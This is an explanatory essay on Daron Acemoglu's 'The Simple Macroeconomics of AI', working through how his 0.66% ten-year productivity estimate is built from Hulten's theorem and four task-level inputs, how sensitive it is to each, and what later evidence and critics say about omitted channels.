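# Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" and Its Low Productivity Estimate

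## The question and the formula

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates how much artificial intelligence will add to US output and productivity over ten years. Acemoglu, an MIT professor and 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, put the gain in total factor productivity at no more than 0.66% over the whole decade, and the gain in GDP at about 1%. Both are far below the best-known forecasts from the year after ChatGPT's release. He reached both figures with a short formula that multiplies the share of the economy AI affects by the average cost saving there.

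The paper exists in several versions. Acemoglu circulated a draft in April 2024 with a slightly higher productivity figure, roughly 0.7% according to Walsh's summary for MIT's business school, *A new look at the economics of AI*. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issues economists' papers before journals publish them, released a working paper in May 2024 whose abstract gives the final figure of 0.66%. The journal *Economic Policy* published the article online in 2024 and in print in 2025, so a citation to Acemoglu (2025) refers to the same work.

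### The forecasts

Acemoglu was responding mainly to forecasts from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise annual US labor productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years. They expected it eventually to raise annual global GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. Acemoglu cites McKinsey's forecast that AI and other automation technologies together could add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies. He also cites Korinek and Suh, who went much further with a baseline scenario in which GDP doubles within a decade.

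GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Labor productivity is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined labor and capital used to make it. A warehouse that buys forklifts will move more pallets per worker, but part of that gain comes from the added capital. TFP rises only when output grows by more than the added labor and capital can account for. Charles Hulten, the economist whose theorem is the basis of Acemoglu's formula, likewise defined productivity change in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978) as the growth of real output left over after subtracting the growth of inputs.

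Acemoglu estimates that after ten years, the level of TFP will be 0.66% higher than it would have been without AI, which adds about 0.064 percentage points, in his rounding, to annual TFP growth. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points is instead an increase in the growth rate in each of ten years, and it compounds to a level about 16% higher. The comparable figure from Acemoglu is his GDP gain of about 1%, because he holds the amount of labor fixed, so GDP and output per worker rise together in his model.

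That still leaves a gap of more than ten to one, but the two estimates cover different decades. Acemoglu's ten years begin now. Hatzius and colleagues start theirs when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, a point that the electric motor and the personal computer reached some 20 years after their invention. Their estimates also range from 0.3 to 3.0 points a year, depending mainly on the difficulty of the tasks AI can do and the number of workers it displaces. In a later article, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Goldman Sachs' economists kept 1.5 points as their estimate for a decade of widespread adoption, but forecast a boost to US growth of only 0.4 percentage points by 2034.

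McKinsey's high figure also shrinks on inspection, because most of it comes from technologies other than generative AI. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* estimates that generative AI alone adds 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth through 2040, and that all technologies together add 0.5 to 3.4 points. Acemoglu's GDP gain of 1% over ten years is about 0.1 points a year, which is at the bottom of McKinsey's range for generative AI, although his estimate is meant to also cover other kinds of AI, such as computer vision.

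Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs disagree mainly about how to get from the share of work AI can affect to a gain in productivity. Hatzius and colleagues at the bank judged that AI could automate a quarter of US work tasks, and Acemoglu starts from a similar share, about a fifth. The bank's economists assumed that AI would fully displace 7% of workers, most of whom would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. For the much larger group whose jobs AI could partly do, they assumed productivity would rise in line with earlier studies of firms that had adopted AI, where the median estimate was 2.6 percentage points a year. Those firms were using older kinds of AI, and the bank's economists warned that the results were hard to extrapolate. Acemoglu instead compares the cost of each affected task before and after AI and adds up the savings.

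### Tasks, and who does them

To add up savings, Acemoglu models the economy as a collection of tasks, the units of work that go into production. Together they produce a single final good that stands for GDP. Either labor or capital, which includes software, can do each task, and firms choose whichever costs less per unit of work. Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour and translates 500 words an hour, which comes to 8 cents a word. If software produces an equally good translation for 2 cents a word, the firm will use the software.

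Acemoglu orders the tasks by labor's relative advantage over capital, from lowest to highest. Capital does every task below a single threshold, and labor does the rest. The model has no time dimension, all its markets are competitive, and workers in the basic version use no tools. Acemoglu concedes that this last assumption is unrealistic, but points to earlier work with the economist Pascual Restrepo in which a version with tools gives very similar results.

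AI can raise productivity in this model through four channels:

- Automation moves the threshold. AI takes over tasks that people used to do, such as simple translation or classifying documents.
- Task complementarity makes workers more productive in tasks they still perform. A programmer who no longer writes routine code by hand has more time for design and debugging.
- Deepening of automation brings better or cheaper machines to tasks that machines already perform, such as automated inventory control.
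- New tasks are kinds of work or products that did not exist before the technology. Acemoglu also puts the reorganization of production under this heading.

The 0.66% estimate counts only automation and task complementarity. Acemoglu leaves out the deepening of automation because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He discusses new tasks separately, including harmful ones such as producing deepfakes. He also sets aside the possibility that AI will speed up science, because large advances of that sort seem unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly objects that these choices leave out the most important channels.

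### Hulten's theorem

The step from individual tasks to the whole economy rests on Hulten's theorem, the result that a small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate TFP by that gain times the activity's share of GDP. The derivation is short. Write GDP as the sum, over all tasks, of each task's price times its quantity:

Y = Σ pᵢ yᵢ

Now let a new technology slightly raise the output that some tasks yield from the same labor and capital. The direct effect on GDP is the extra quantity of each task, valued at its price:

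dY = Σ pᵢ dyᵢ

Dividing both sides by GDP turns this into percentages. Each task's proportional improvement gets a weight equal to that task's share of GDP:

dY / Y = Σ (pᵢ yᵢ / Y) × (dyᵢ / yᵢ)

Since total labor and capital have not changed, the result is also the change in TFP. If the average improvement across the affected tasks is π, the sum collapses to the formula that Acemoglu uses:

TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × π

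The second step is surprising because a new technology changes prices, and workers and machines move between tasks in response, yet the equation leaves out this movement. It can do so because competition has already evened out the value of work across tasks. Suppose an hour of work adds $30 of value in both call handling and bookkeeping. If it added more in one, employers there would bid workers away from the other until the values matched. When AI makes call handling slightly cheaper and an employer moves an hour of work into bookkeeping, the economy loses about $30 of call handling and gains about $30 of bookkeeping. A gap between the two values opens as more hours move, but for a small change in technology both the gap and the number of hours are small, and the net gain is roughly their product. If each is around 1%, the product is around one ten-thousandth.

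Economists call the general principle the envelope theorem. An efficient economy already uses its resources as well as it can, so a small reallocation hardly changes output. Price changes cancel out for a related reason, since the seller of a task loses what the buyer gains from a lower price.

For example, suppose GDP is $1,000 billion, and AI cuts costs by 20% in tasks worth $100 billion, or 10% of GDP. Those tasks now need only $80 billion of labor and capital, and the other $20 billion can produce something else. TFP therefore rises by 2%, which is 10% times 20%. A 40% saving in tasks worth 5% of GDP would have the same effect. For a given saving, it doesn't matter whether software replaces workers or helps them, so Acemoglu can treat automation and task complementarity together.

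Hulten's original version is a little more general. It weights each producer by its sales relative to GDP, and these weights add up to more than one because the cost of flour, for example, is part of both the mill's sales and the bakery's. In Acemoglu's model, tasks go directly into the final good, so each task's weight is its share of GDP.

### Where the theorem stops being exact

The argument about the $30 hours depends on competition. A firm with market power charges more than its costs, so an extra hour of work there adds more value than the same hour in a competitive firm. Moving workers between the two therefore changes GDP even when technology barely changes. The economist David Baqaee, in an essay for EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), reports that shifts of resources between firms accounted for about half of US TFP growth from 1997 to 2014, once he and his coauthor allowed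 for firms' differing markups. AI could help high-markup firms grow or expose them to new rivals, and Acemoglu's formula has no term for either. Acemoglu responds that a non-competitive version of his model, also built with Restrepo, would not materially change his results. Baqaee's figure is at least a reason for caution, because even a modest reallocation effect would be noticeable next to a total as small as 0.66%.

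The theorem also describes only small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) analyze large ones in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. They compare Walmart with the US electricity industry, each with sales of about 4% of GDP. By Hulten's theorem, a given loss of productivity in either should do the same damage, but losing much of the electricity supply would plainly be worse. Customers have few alternatives to electricity, so when it becomes scarce they spend more of their income on it, and its share of the economy grows as its productivity falls. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this effect almost tripled the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output, from 0.23% to 0.61%.

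The effect runs in the opposite direction for productivity gains. When one activity becomes much cheaper and others cannot easily take advantage of it, its share of spending shrinks, and further improvements in it add less to overall productivity. Spending shifts toward activities whose productivity is growing slowly, which is known as Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this took 20 percentage points off cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014. If AI made the tasks it can do very cheap, the tasks it cannot do would hold back growth in the same way.

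The strength of this drag depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far the mix of tasks shifts when their relative costs change. At an elasticity of 1, each task keeps a constant share of spending whatever it costs, while at zero the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. Acemoglu uses 0.5, an estimate by the economist Anders Humlum, which means a 10% fall in a task's relative cost raises its relative use by only about 5%.

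The toy economy shows how much this matters. Let s be the affected tasks' initial share of GDP, c their new cost as a fraction of the old one, and σ the elasticity. With labor as the only input, output rises by a factor of [1 − s + s × c^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ)), or c^(−s) when σ is exactly 1. For tasks worth 10% of GDP, the gains are:

| Fall in cost | Share × saving | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
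|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 15.2% | 25.9% |

The elasticity hardly matters for a 20% saving but matters a great deal for a 90% saving, which is a tenfold rise in productivity. With the larger saving, output rises by 26% if spending shares are constant but by only 15% at Acemoglu's elasticity, because the affected tasks shrink from 10% of spending to about 3%. Baqaee and Farhi describe this damping.

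Even so, the product of share and cost saving is the lowest figure in its row. Producers can always keep the old mix of tasks and use the freed labor to make more of everything, which already yields slightly more than the formula gives. They will change the mix only if doing so yields even more. In an efficient economy, the formula therefore gives the minimum gain for a given set of savings, however poorly tasks substitute for one another.

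The floor is also close to the exact answer for changes of the size Acemoglu considers. His baseline is a 14.4% saving in tasks worth 4.6% of GDP, which gives a gain of between 0.67% at an elasticity of 0 and 0.72% at an elasticity of 1. A much larger estimate would require larger inputs or channels that the formula leaves out.

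## How the 0.66% figure is built

Acemoglu's baseline is the product of four numbers: the share of tasks exposed to AI (20%), the fraction of those tasks in which using AI would be profitable (23%), the share of labor costs that AI saves in those tasks (27%) and labor's share of total costs (0.535). He took the first three from studies that other researchers released between early 2023 and early 2024. Those researchers were not forecasting productivity over ten years, and they looked at different technologies, so the estimate depends heavily on how compatible their numbers are.

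### Exposed tasks: 20%

The US Labor Department's O\*NET database breaks about a thousand occupations into 19,265 tasks. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, assess whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task, with no loss of quality. A task counted as directly exposed if a chat tool such as ChatGPT would be enough. Some tasks would need additional software built on the model, and the rest were not exposed. In the worked examples given to GPT-4, repairing faulty products was not exposed because it is done by hand, while negotiating a contract would need extra software that many people would have to agree to use.

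GPT-4 rated 14% of tasks as directly exposed, and 56% when the extra software was included. Human raters arrived at 15% and 47%. Eloundou and colleagues prefer a measure that gives half weight to tasks that need the software, which comes to 35% by GPT-4's ratings and 31% by the human ones.

Acemoglu used another score from the same project, an automation index. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes its job-level version as the share of a job that a language model can fully automate. Across tasks, the index has a correlation of about 0.94 with the half-weight measure, so mostly the same tasks count as exposed under both. Acemoglu then set task scores of 50% or less to zero. He weighted the remainder by the wage bill, meaning an occupation counts in proportion to its workers' total pay, and arrived at about 20%. The weighting matters because better-paid occupations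 tend to be more exposed.

The cutoff is open to objection because a task that AI could do 40% of adds nothing to the total, even though Acemoglu means to count AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them. Using the half-weight average of 35% instead of his 20% would raise the formula's TFP gain to about 1.2%.

The ratings are also rough. Across tasks, GPT-4's labels for direct exposure had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human ones. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so they knew more about the models than about the jobs. Barbers came out as fairly exposed, partly because the main analysis ignored how important each task is to the job. Many such errors should cancel out in an average over the whole economy, and the human and GPT-4 averages are close. The total is much more sensitive to how tasks are counted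 when AI can do them only partly or only with extra software.

### Profitable share: 23%

Even when AI can do a task, using it may cost a firm more than it saves. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how often this happens in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They searched the Labor Department's database by hand and found 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as checking trays for missing items. They asked people who knew the jobs how accurate the work had to be, estimated what it would cost to build and run a system that accurate, and compared this with the cost of the workers.

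Their example is a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 and devote about 6% of their work to checking the quality of ingredients. That labor costs roughly $14,000 a year, or $65,000 after discounting over an AI system's assumed five-year life. In the model, engineering alone costs $1.765 million up front and $243,000 a year for maintenance. A large manufacturer could spread these costs over hundreds of inspectors, but the bakery would pay far more for the system than it would save in labor.

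Svanberg and colleagues found that vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US nonfarm businesses, and that 23% of that pay goes to tasks that individual firms could profitably automate "at today's costs". The 23% figure describes the early 2020s, but Acemoglu applies it to the next ten years. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, in which some of the same researchers summarize the work, describes two phases of automation. Firms first automate the tasks that are already worth automating, and then progress slows until costs fall a lot or new business models appear. The 23% covers only the first phase, though part of the second could well fall within the ten years Acemoglu considers.

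Acemoglu also extends the figure from computer vision to all AI, which he concedes is "not an innocuous step". Svanberg and colleagues expected their economic model to carry over to language, but they noted that language models generalize across contexts much better than vision models do, and that firms often already have the text needed to customize them. Much language work needs no custom system. A $30-a-month subscription for an employee who costs $45 an hour pays for itself if it saves eight hours a year, and small firms can buy it on the same terms as large ones.

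Svanberg and colleagues estimated that if a single vision system could do each task for the entire US economy, automation would already cost less than human labor for tasks that account for 88% of the pay for vision work. General-purpose language models are closer to that case than to the bakery's. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vision systems would reach such a scale soon, because suppliers must win over many separate firms and need data that those firms may not want to share. Some of these obstacles also apply to language models, for example when a model needs information about a company's products and internal rules.

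A later model from an overlapping team gives a lower figure for custom systems. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to workers, since the last few points of accuracy are the most expensive. They found that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating at the firm level, mostly through partial automation, and that this figure rises sharply when firms share systems. They expected it to be considerably larger with language models included. So 23% may be too high for custom vision systems, but it is probably too low for AI that firms can buy ready-made. Of the four inputs, the 23% figure has the weakest connection to what Acemoglu uses it to measure.

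### Labor cost saving: 27%

The 27% is the average of two results, 40% and 14%. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) paid 453 college-educated professionals to do two short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and delicate emails. They gave a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT for the second task. These participants took 40% less time than the others, and evaluators rated the quality of their work 18% higher.

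Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a large software company. The company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats, so the researchers could compare agents who had the tool with agents still waiting for it. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more issues per hour. The gain was about a third for the newest and least skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced.

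The 40% is time saved, while the 14% is extra output per hour. An agent who resolves 14% more issues per hour spends about 12% less time on each one, since 1/1.14 is 0.877. Expressing both results as time saved lowers the average to 26% and changes the final estimate only slightly, from 0.66% to 0.64%.

More importantly, the average rests on only two studies with very different results. The formula gives 0.98% with the writing result alone and 0.34% with the customer support result alone. Neither figure includes the cost of the AI itself, so both slightly overstate the saving. However, the formula also understates the benefit, because it counts the time that Noy and Zhang's participants saved but not the improvement in their writing.

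Acemoglu left out a third study, which found a larger effect. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple JavaScript web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished in 55.8% less time. The omission is defensible because the assignment was a small, self-contained program of a kind common in public code, while most programming involves changing large existing systems. But the writing tasks were also short and self-contained. Averaging all three studies raises the labor cost saving to 36.6% and the TFP gain to 0.90%.

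The 27% also fits poorly with the exposure ratings. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if its automation score is above 50%, then assumes that AI saves 27% of the labor in it. If AI could do more than half of such a task, the saving should be larger, and a 50% saving would raise the TFP gain to 1.2%. Eloundou and colleagues guessed that actual time savings would be lower than the ratings implied, which was one reason they set a high bar for exposure. The lower, measured saving is a reasonable choice, but it came from people using AI as an assistant, while the 23% came from a model of AI replacing people in a task, which is usually much more expensive to introduce.

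### Labor's share of costs, and the result

When AI saves 27% of the labor in a task, it saves a smaller share of the total cost, because the task also uses buildings, equipment and other capital. Acemoglu therefore multiplies the 27% by labor's share of costs, 0.535, to get an overall cost saving of 14.4%. This assumes that AI saves no capital. But when a support agent needs less time per customer, the desk and computer are also free sooner. If AI saved 27% of the capital too, the TFP gain would be 1.2%. That is an upper limit, because AI requires capital of its own, including data centers.

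The whole calculation fits on two lines:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, the affected share of GDP

0.046 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

The April 2024 draft gave 0.71%. The difference most likely comes from labor's share of costs, because a share of 0.57 gives 0.71% when the other three inputs are unchanged. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the baseline | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
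| None | 0.66% |
| Labor's share of costs 0.57 | 0.71% |
| Labor cost saving 36.6%, the average of all three studies | 0.90% |
| Profitable share 33%, the highest that Svanberg and colleagues get by changing one cost assumption | 0.95% |
| Exposed share 35%, the half-weight measure | 1.2% |
| Profitable share 49%, with free data and computing and a small engineering team | 1.4% |
| Profitable share 88%, with one system for the whole economy | 2.5% |

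### Inputs from 2023

A common objection is that these inputs reflect AI as it was in 2023, although the estimate is meant to cover the following ten years. Noy and Zhang's participants used the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023, and the customer support assistant ran on an even earlier model. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the exposure ratings, describes them as measuring what a language model could technically do in early 2023. However, the ratings did allow for software that nobody had built yet.

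Newer ratings raise exposure for some tasks and lower it for others. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) repeated the rating exercise with models that had to look up evidence and consider whether a task requires physical work or a person on site. Some tasks that had needed extra software in 2023 were now directly exposed, because current systems can browse the web and operate digital tools. But the new ratings also put substantially more tasks in the unexposed group, because the models were less ready to assume time savings in doubtful cases. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which used seven models to rate 18,796 tasks, found that the results depend most on how much a task counts toward exposure when AI can help only after integration with other software. Better AI does not settle that choice, which also accounts for the difference between 14% and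 56% in the original ratings.

The evidence of progress is clearer for tasks that were already exposed. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, which they regard as a fast scenario. An answer that needs no edits saves nearly all the work except giving instructions and checking the result. A labor cost saving of 27% would then be too low for many exposed tasks, and a saving of 60% would raise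 the TFP gain to 1.5%.

Field experiments published in 2025 do not yet show savings that large. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials with 4,867 software developers at three companies and found that a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, equivalent to about 21% less time per task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by the research group METR, found that 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. Both results suggest that AI may do well on an isolated task but save little time in a real job. Neither is strong evidence about 2026, because the companies in the larger study were testing early coding assistants, and METR's trial ended before agents that carry out long programming tasks on their own were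 widely used.

Prices have changed the most. Acemoglu considers a scenario in which AI costs fall by 10% a year, to 35% of their starting level after a decade. Svanberg and colleagues simulated the same rate for vision systems and found that even in 2042, automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for less than half of the pay for vision work. If costs fell by 50% a year, that share would reach half by 2026. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At 10% a year, a 13-fold fall would take 24 years. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

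Acemoglu responds that computing is only part of the cost of using AI. The vision model's estimates support this. Renting enough computing to do the work of one full-time employee costs at most $800 a year, while the engineering to set up the system costs $1.765 million. Even with free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the profitable share reaches only 49%, because so many tasks are scattered across small firms. A 13-fold fall in the price of computing therefore cuts a firm's total cost of using AI by much less than 13-fold.

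But engineering costs can also fall. Svanberg and colleagues noted that automation would become cheaper if general models could do tasks without customization, and Eloundou and colleagues expected language models to help build the software that makes them useful. If such changes raised the profitable share of exposed tasks to 100%, the TFP gain would be 2.9%. Smaller changes to several inputs can raise the gain more because the formula multiplies them. An exposed share of 35%, a profitable share of 49% and a labor cost saving of 40% would together raise it to 3.7%, more than five times the baseline.

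## Corrections for hard tasks, investment and omitted gains

Newer inputs raise the estimated TFP gain, but Acemoglu also makes a correction that lowers his own figure from 0.66% to 0.53%. He argues that the experiments behind the 27% labor cost saving covered tasks that suit AI unusually well, and that AI will save less on other tasks. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more. His estimates leave out better machines, new kinds of work and faster science, and much of the criticism of the paper concerns those omissions.

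### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link from action to result. Boiling an egg meets both criteria, because anyone can see whether the egg came out as intended, and the result depends on little besides the time in hot water. Writing a well-known programming subroutine also qualifies, because the code either works or crashes.

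Acemoglu's example of a hard-to-learn task is diagnosing a persistent cough and proposing a treatment. Many past events may have combined to cause the cough, some of the possible conditions are rare, and there is no large, reliable dataset of successful diagnoses and cures. So AI must learn from what doctors usually do. It cannot copy only the best doctors, because identifying them would require knowing whose diagnoses were right. He concludes that AI will tend to perform hard tasks about as well as the average person who does them, so the savings are likely to be small.

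"Easy" here means easy for AI to learn, not easy for people. The largest savings come from easy tasks that are expensive for people to do.

To estimate how many tasks are easy, Acemoglu and a research assistant sorted the 4,089 tasks that counted as exposed. They labeled verbs in the task descriptions as easy, such as "compute," "draft" and "transcribe," or hard, such as "diagnose," "advise" and "hire." They also labeled 332 broader work activities and used software to group tasks with similar wording. They then classified 500 tasks by hand and trained a statistical model to reproduce those judgments from the verbs, activities and word groups. The model classified 72.6% of all 4,089 tasks, weighted by pay, as easy.

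Some of the labels are doubtful. Evaluating a project's feasibility counts as easy, although a company may not learn for years whether the evaluation was right. The model also gives a 67% probability that writing reports or papers on climate studies is easy, largely because it treats "write" as an easy verb. Acemoglu thinks this estimate understates the difficulty.

The saving in hard tasks is an assumption. Acemoglu had no measurements for such tasks, so he looked at how savings varied across the three experiments: 56% in programming, 40% in writing and 14% in customer support, which he considers the most complex of the three. He assumed that hard tasks would save half as much as customer support, or 7%. Multiplying by labor's share of costs gives an overall saving of 3.7%, compared with 14.4% for easy tasks. Easy tasks that AI affects make up 3.3% of GDP and hard ones 1.3%, so the TFP gain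 is:

0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53%

These rounded inputs give 0.52%, and the unrounded ones give 0.53%. The result is not very sensitive to the 7% because hard tasks are a small part of the total. The gain would be 0.48% if AI saved no labor in hard tasks and 0.75% if it saved 40%. The calculation also assumes that using AI is profitable in the same share of easy and hard tasks, 23%, and there is no evidence for or against this.

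Acemoglu gives two more reasons to regard 0.66% as an upper bound, but does not quantify them. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and companies may need many years to reorganize around a new technology before they benefit from it.

### Diagnosis and mathematics

Recent results in diagnosis, a good test case, contradict the claim that AI will only match average humans in hard tasks. In a study published in April 2026, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency room cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that the model was compared with two experienced physicians and had only the health records available to them at the time.

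Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. It also chose tests with lower estimated costs, although IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that this was in a controlled simulation.

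One likely reason is that AI learns diagnosis partly from medical literature, which includes many cases in which later tests confirmed the cause, and not only by copying individual doctors. Even where AI learns from doctors' judgments, it can outperform the typical doctor, because doctors make different mistakes and a model trained on all their judgments can average some of those mistakes out.

Treatment fits Acemoglu's argument better than diagnosis does. In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), the physician Andrew Parsons argues that doctors are still better than AI at deciding what to do after a diagnosis, such as which treatments to try and what to monitor. These decisions often have no single right answer for AI to learn from. The cough example therefore combines diagnosis, which AI already does well, with treatment, which remains hard.

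Better diagnoses also do not necessarily save labor, which is what the formula counts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe more accurate diagnoses, which benefit patients, but also false reliance, which limits how much checking doctors can safely skip. In a clinical trial of certified diagnostic software, by contrast, doctors saved time but were no more accurate, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

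Mathematics meets only one of Acemoglu's two criteria. No simple rule leads from a conjecture to its proof, so proofs are hard for people to find, but success is easy to verify because software such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, with no human proof to copy. A Lean version followed a day later. OpenAI describes the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

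Acemoglu allows for such cases in a footnote on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This task has no simple link from action to result, but the right answer is observable, so an AI with enough computing power can do better than people. Mathematics suggests that AlphaFold is not an isolated case. If a clear measure of success is often enough for AI to do well, requiring a simple link as well puts too many tasks in the hard category. However, moving every hard task to the easy category only raises the estimate back to 0.66%.

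### From TFP to GDP

The formula gives the extra output from the same labor and capital. Higher productivity also makes investment more attractive, and the added capital raises output further:

GDP gain = TFP gain + capital's share of income × growth in capital

Acemoglu puts capital's share at 0.43. If capital grows at the same rate as GDP, the GDP gain appears on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives:

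GDP gain = TFP gain / 0.57

Dividing by 0.57 converts a TFP gain of 0.66% into a GDP gain of 1.16%, and 0.53% into 0.93%. This is correct only if capital grows in proportion to GDP, though Acemoglu describes it as growing in proportion to TFP. If capital grew only as fast as TFP, the 0.66% TFP gain would raise GDP by 0.94% instead of 1.16%.

He starts with this modest increase in capital because companies that use generative AI do not seem to need large investments, unlike the companies that develop it. He also considers a larger investment response, based on a model he and Restrepo built to study earlier automation. With that response, GDP rises by 1.56%, or by 1.4% after the correction for hard tasks. These are upper bounds because he assumes that all the new capital is in place within ten years and that investors do not demand a higher return for supplying it.

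In his model, the additional 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points of GDP do not make people better off. Companies add machines until the last one earns just enough to cover its cost, so the extra output pays for the extra machines. Consumption rises by the TFP gain divided by 0.57 in both cases, which is 1.16% or 0.93%.

In a 2024 post about the April draft on the blog *Marginal Revolution*, the economist Tyler Cowen objects to using TFP to measure welfare. He argues that welfare depends on the total benefit to consumers and producers beyond what they pay or spend, which TFP does not fully capture. The objection matters little in a model with only one final good, but it becomes important when AI creates products that people could not buy before.

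In the model with larger investment, average wages rise by 0.8% to 1% over ten years, less than GDP does, and capital's share of income increases by about 0.3 percentage points. Inequality between groups of workers barely changes, although women with little education, especially white women born in the US, may earn slightly less.

### Harmful new tasks

Some new tasks could raise GDP while making people worse off. Acemoglu mentions manipulative advertising, addictive social media and cyberattacks. He illustrates the possible harm with an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues on college students who used TikTok or Instagram. On average, the students would have paid $53 a month to keep using a platform while others were on it, but would have paid $19 a month to get everyone in their network, including themselves, off it. Acemoglu treats this as $19 of harm for every $53 of revenue,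 or 36%. If such activities add 2% to GDP, they reduce welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of GDP.

The May 2024 working paper and the published article each give this loss as 0.072% in one place. That is a misprint for 0.72%, which is 0.02 × 0.36 and the figure given elsewhere in the article.

The 2% consists mostly of the existing revenues of Meta, Alphabet and three other technology companies, including revenue from ordinary search ads, so it is not a forecast of what AI will add. Cowen also doubts that AI resembles social media in this respect. He argues that people use the image generator Midjourney because they enjoy it, not because their friends use it and they feel they must. The calculation shows how GDP and welfare could diverge, but gives little reason to expect a loss of this size.

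### Better machines

Acemoglu leaves out the deepening of automation, meaning better machines in tasks already automated. To justify this, he cites Eloundou and colleagues, who found that occupations highly exposed to AI tend to have low exposure to robots and to involve little routine manual work.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, argues that chatbots' effect on office work is a poor reason for leaving out the channel, because Acemoglu says that his estimate covers all of AI. Companies also use the underlying technology to train robots, operate self-driving cars and detect credit card fraud. Tabarrok adds that better machines drove much of the growth of the second industrial revolution, when electricity, machine tools and cheap steel improved production that was already mechanized.

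Hulten's theorem gives a sense of how much the omission could matter. Capital earns 43% of income, so making all capital 1.5% more productive over ten years would raise TFP by about 0.65%, which alone would double Acemoglu's estimate. But capital includes buildings, which AI may hardly affect, so computers, vehicles and factory equipment would have to improve by considerably more than 1.5% to reach that average.

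Historical evidence supports Tabarrok's view that better machines matter. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used a task model much like Acemoglu's to divide past US growth among its sources. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Since 1950, all sources other than better machines, including improvements in labor, have together contributed about -0.1% a year to TFP growth in the private business sector, so better machines account for essentially all of it.

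Jones and Tonetti show that moving a task from workers to machines adds nothing to TFP at the moment of the switch, because a firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterward, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If it improves 3% a year faster, the task costs about a quarter less after ten years than it would with a worker.

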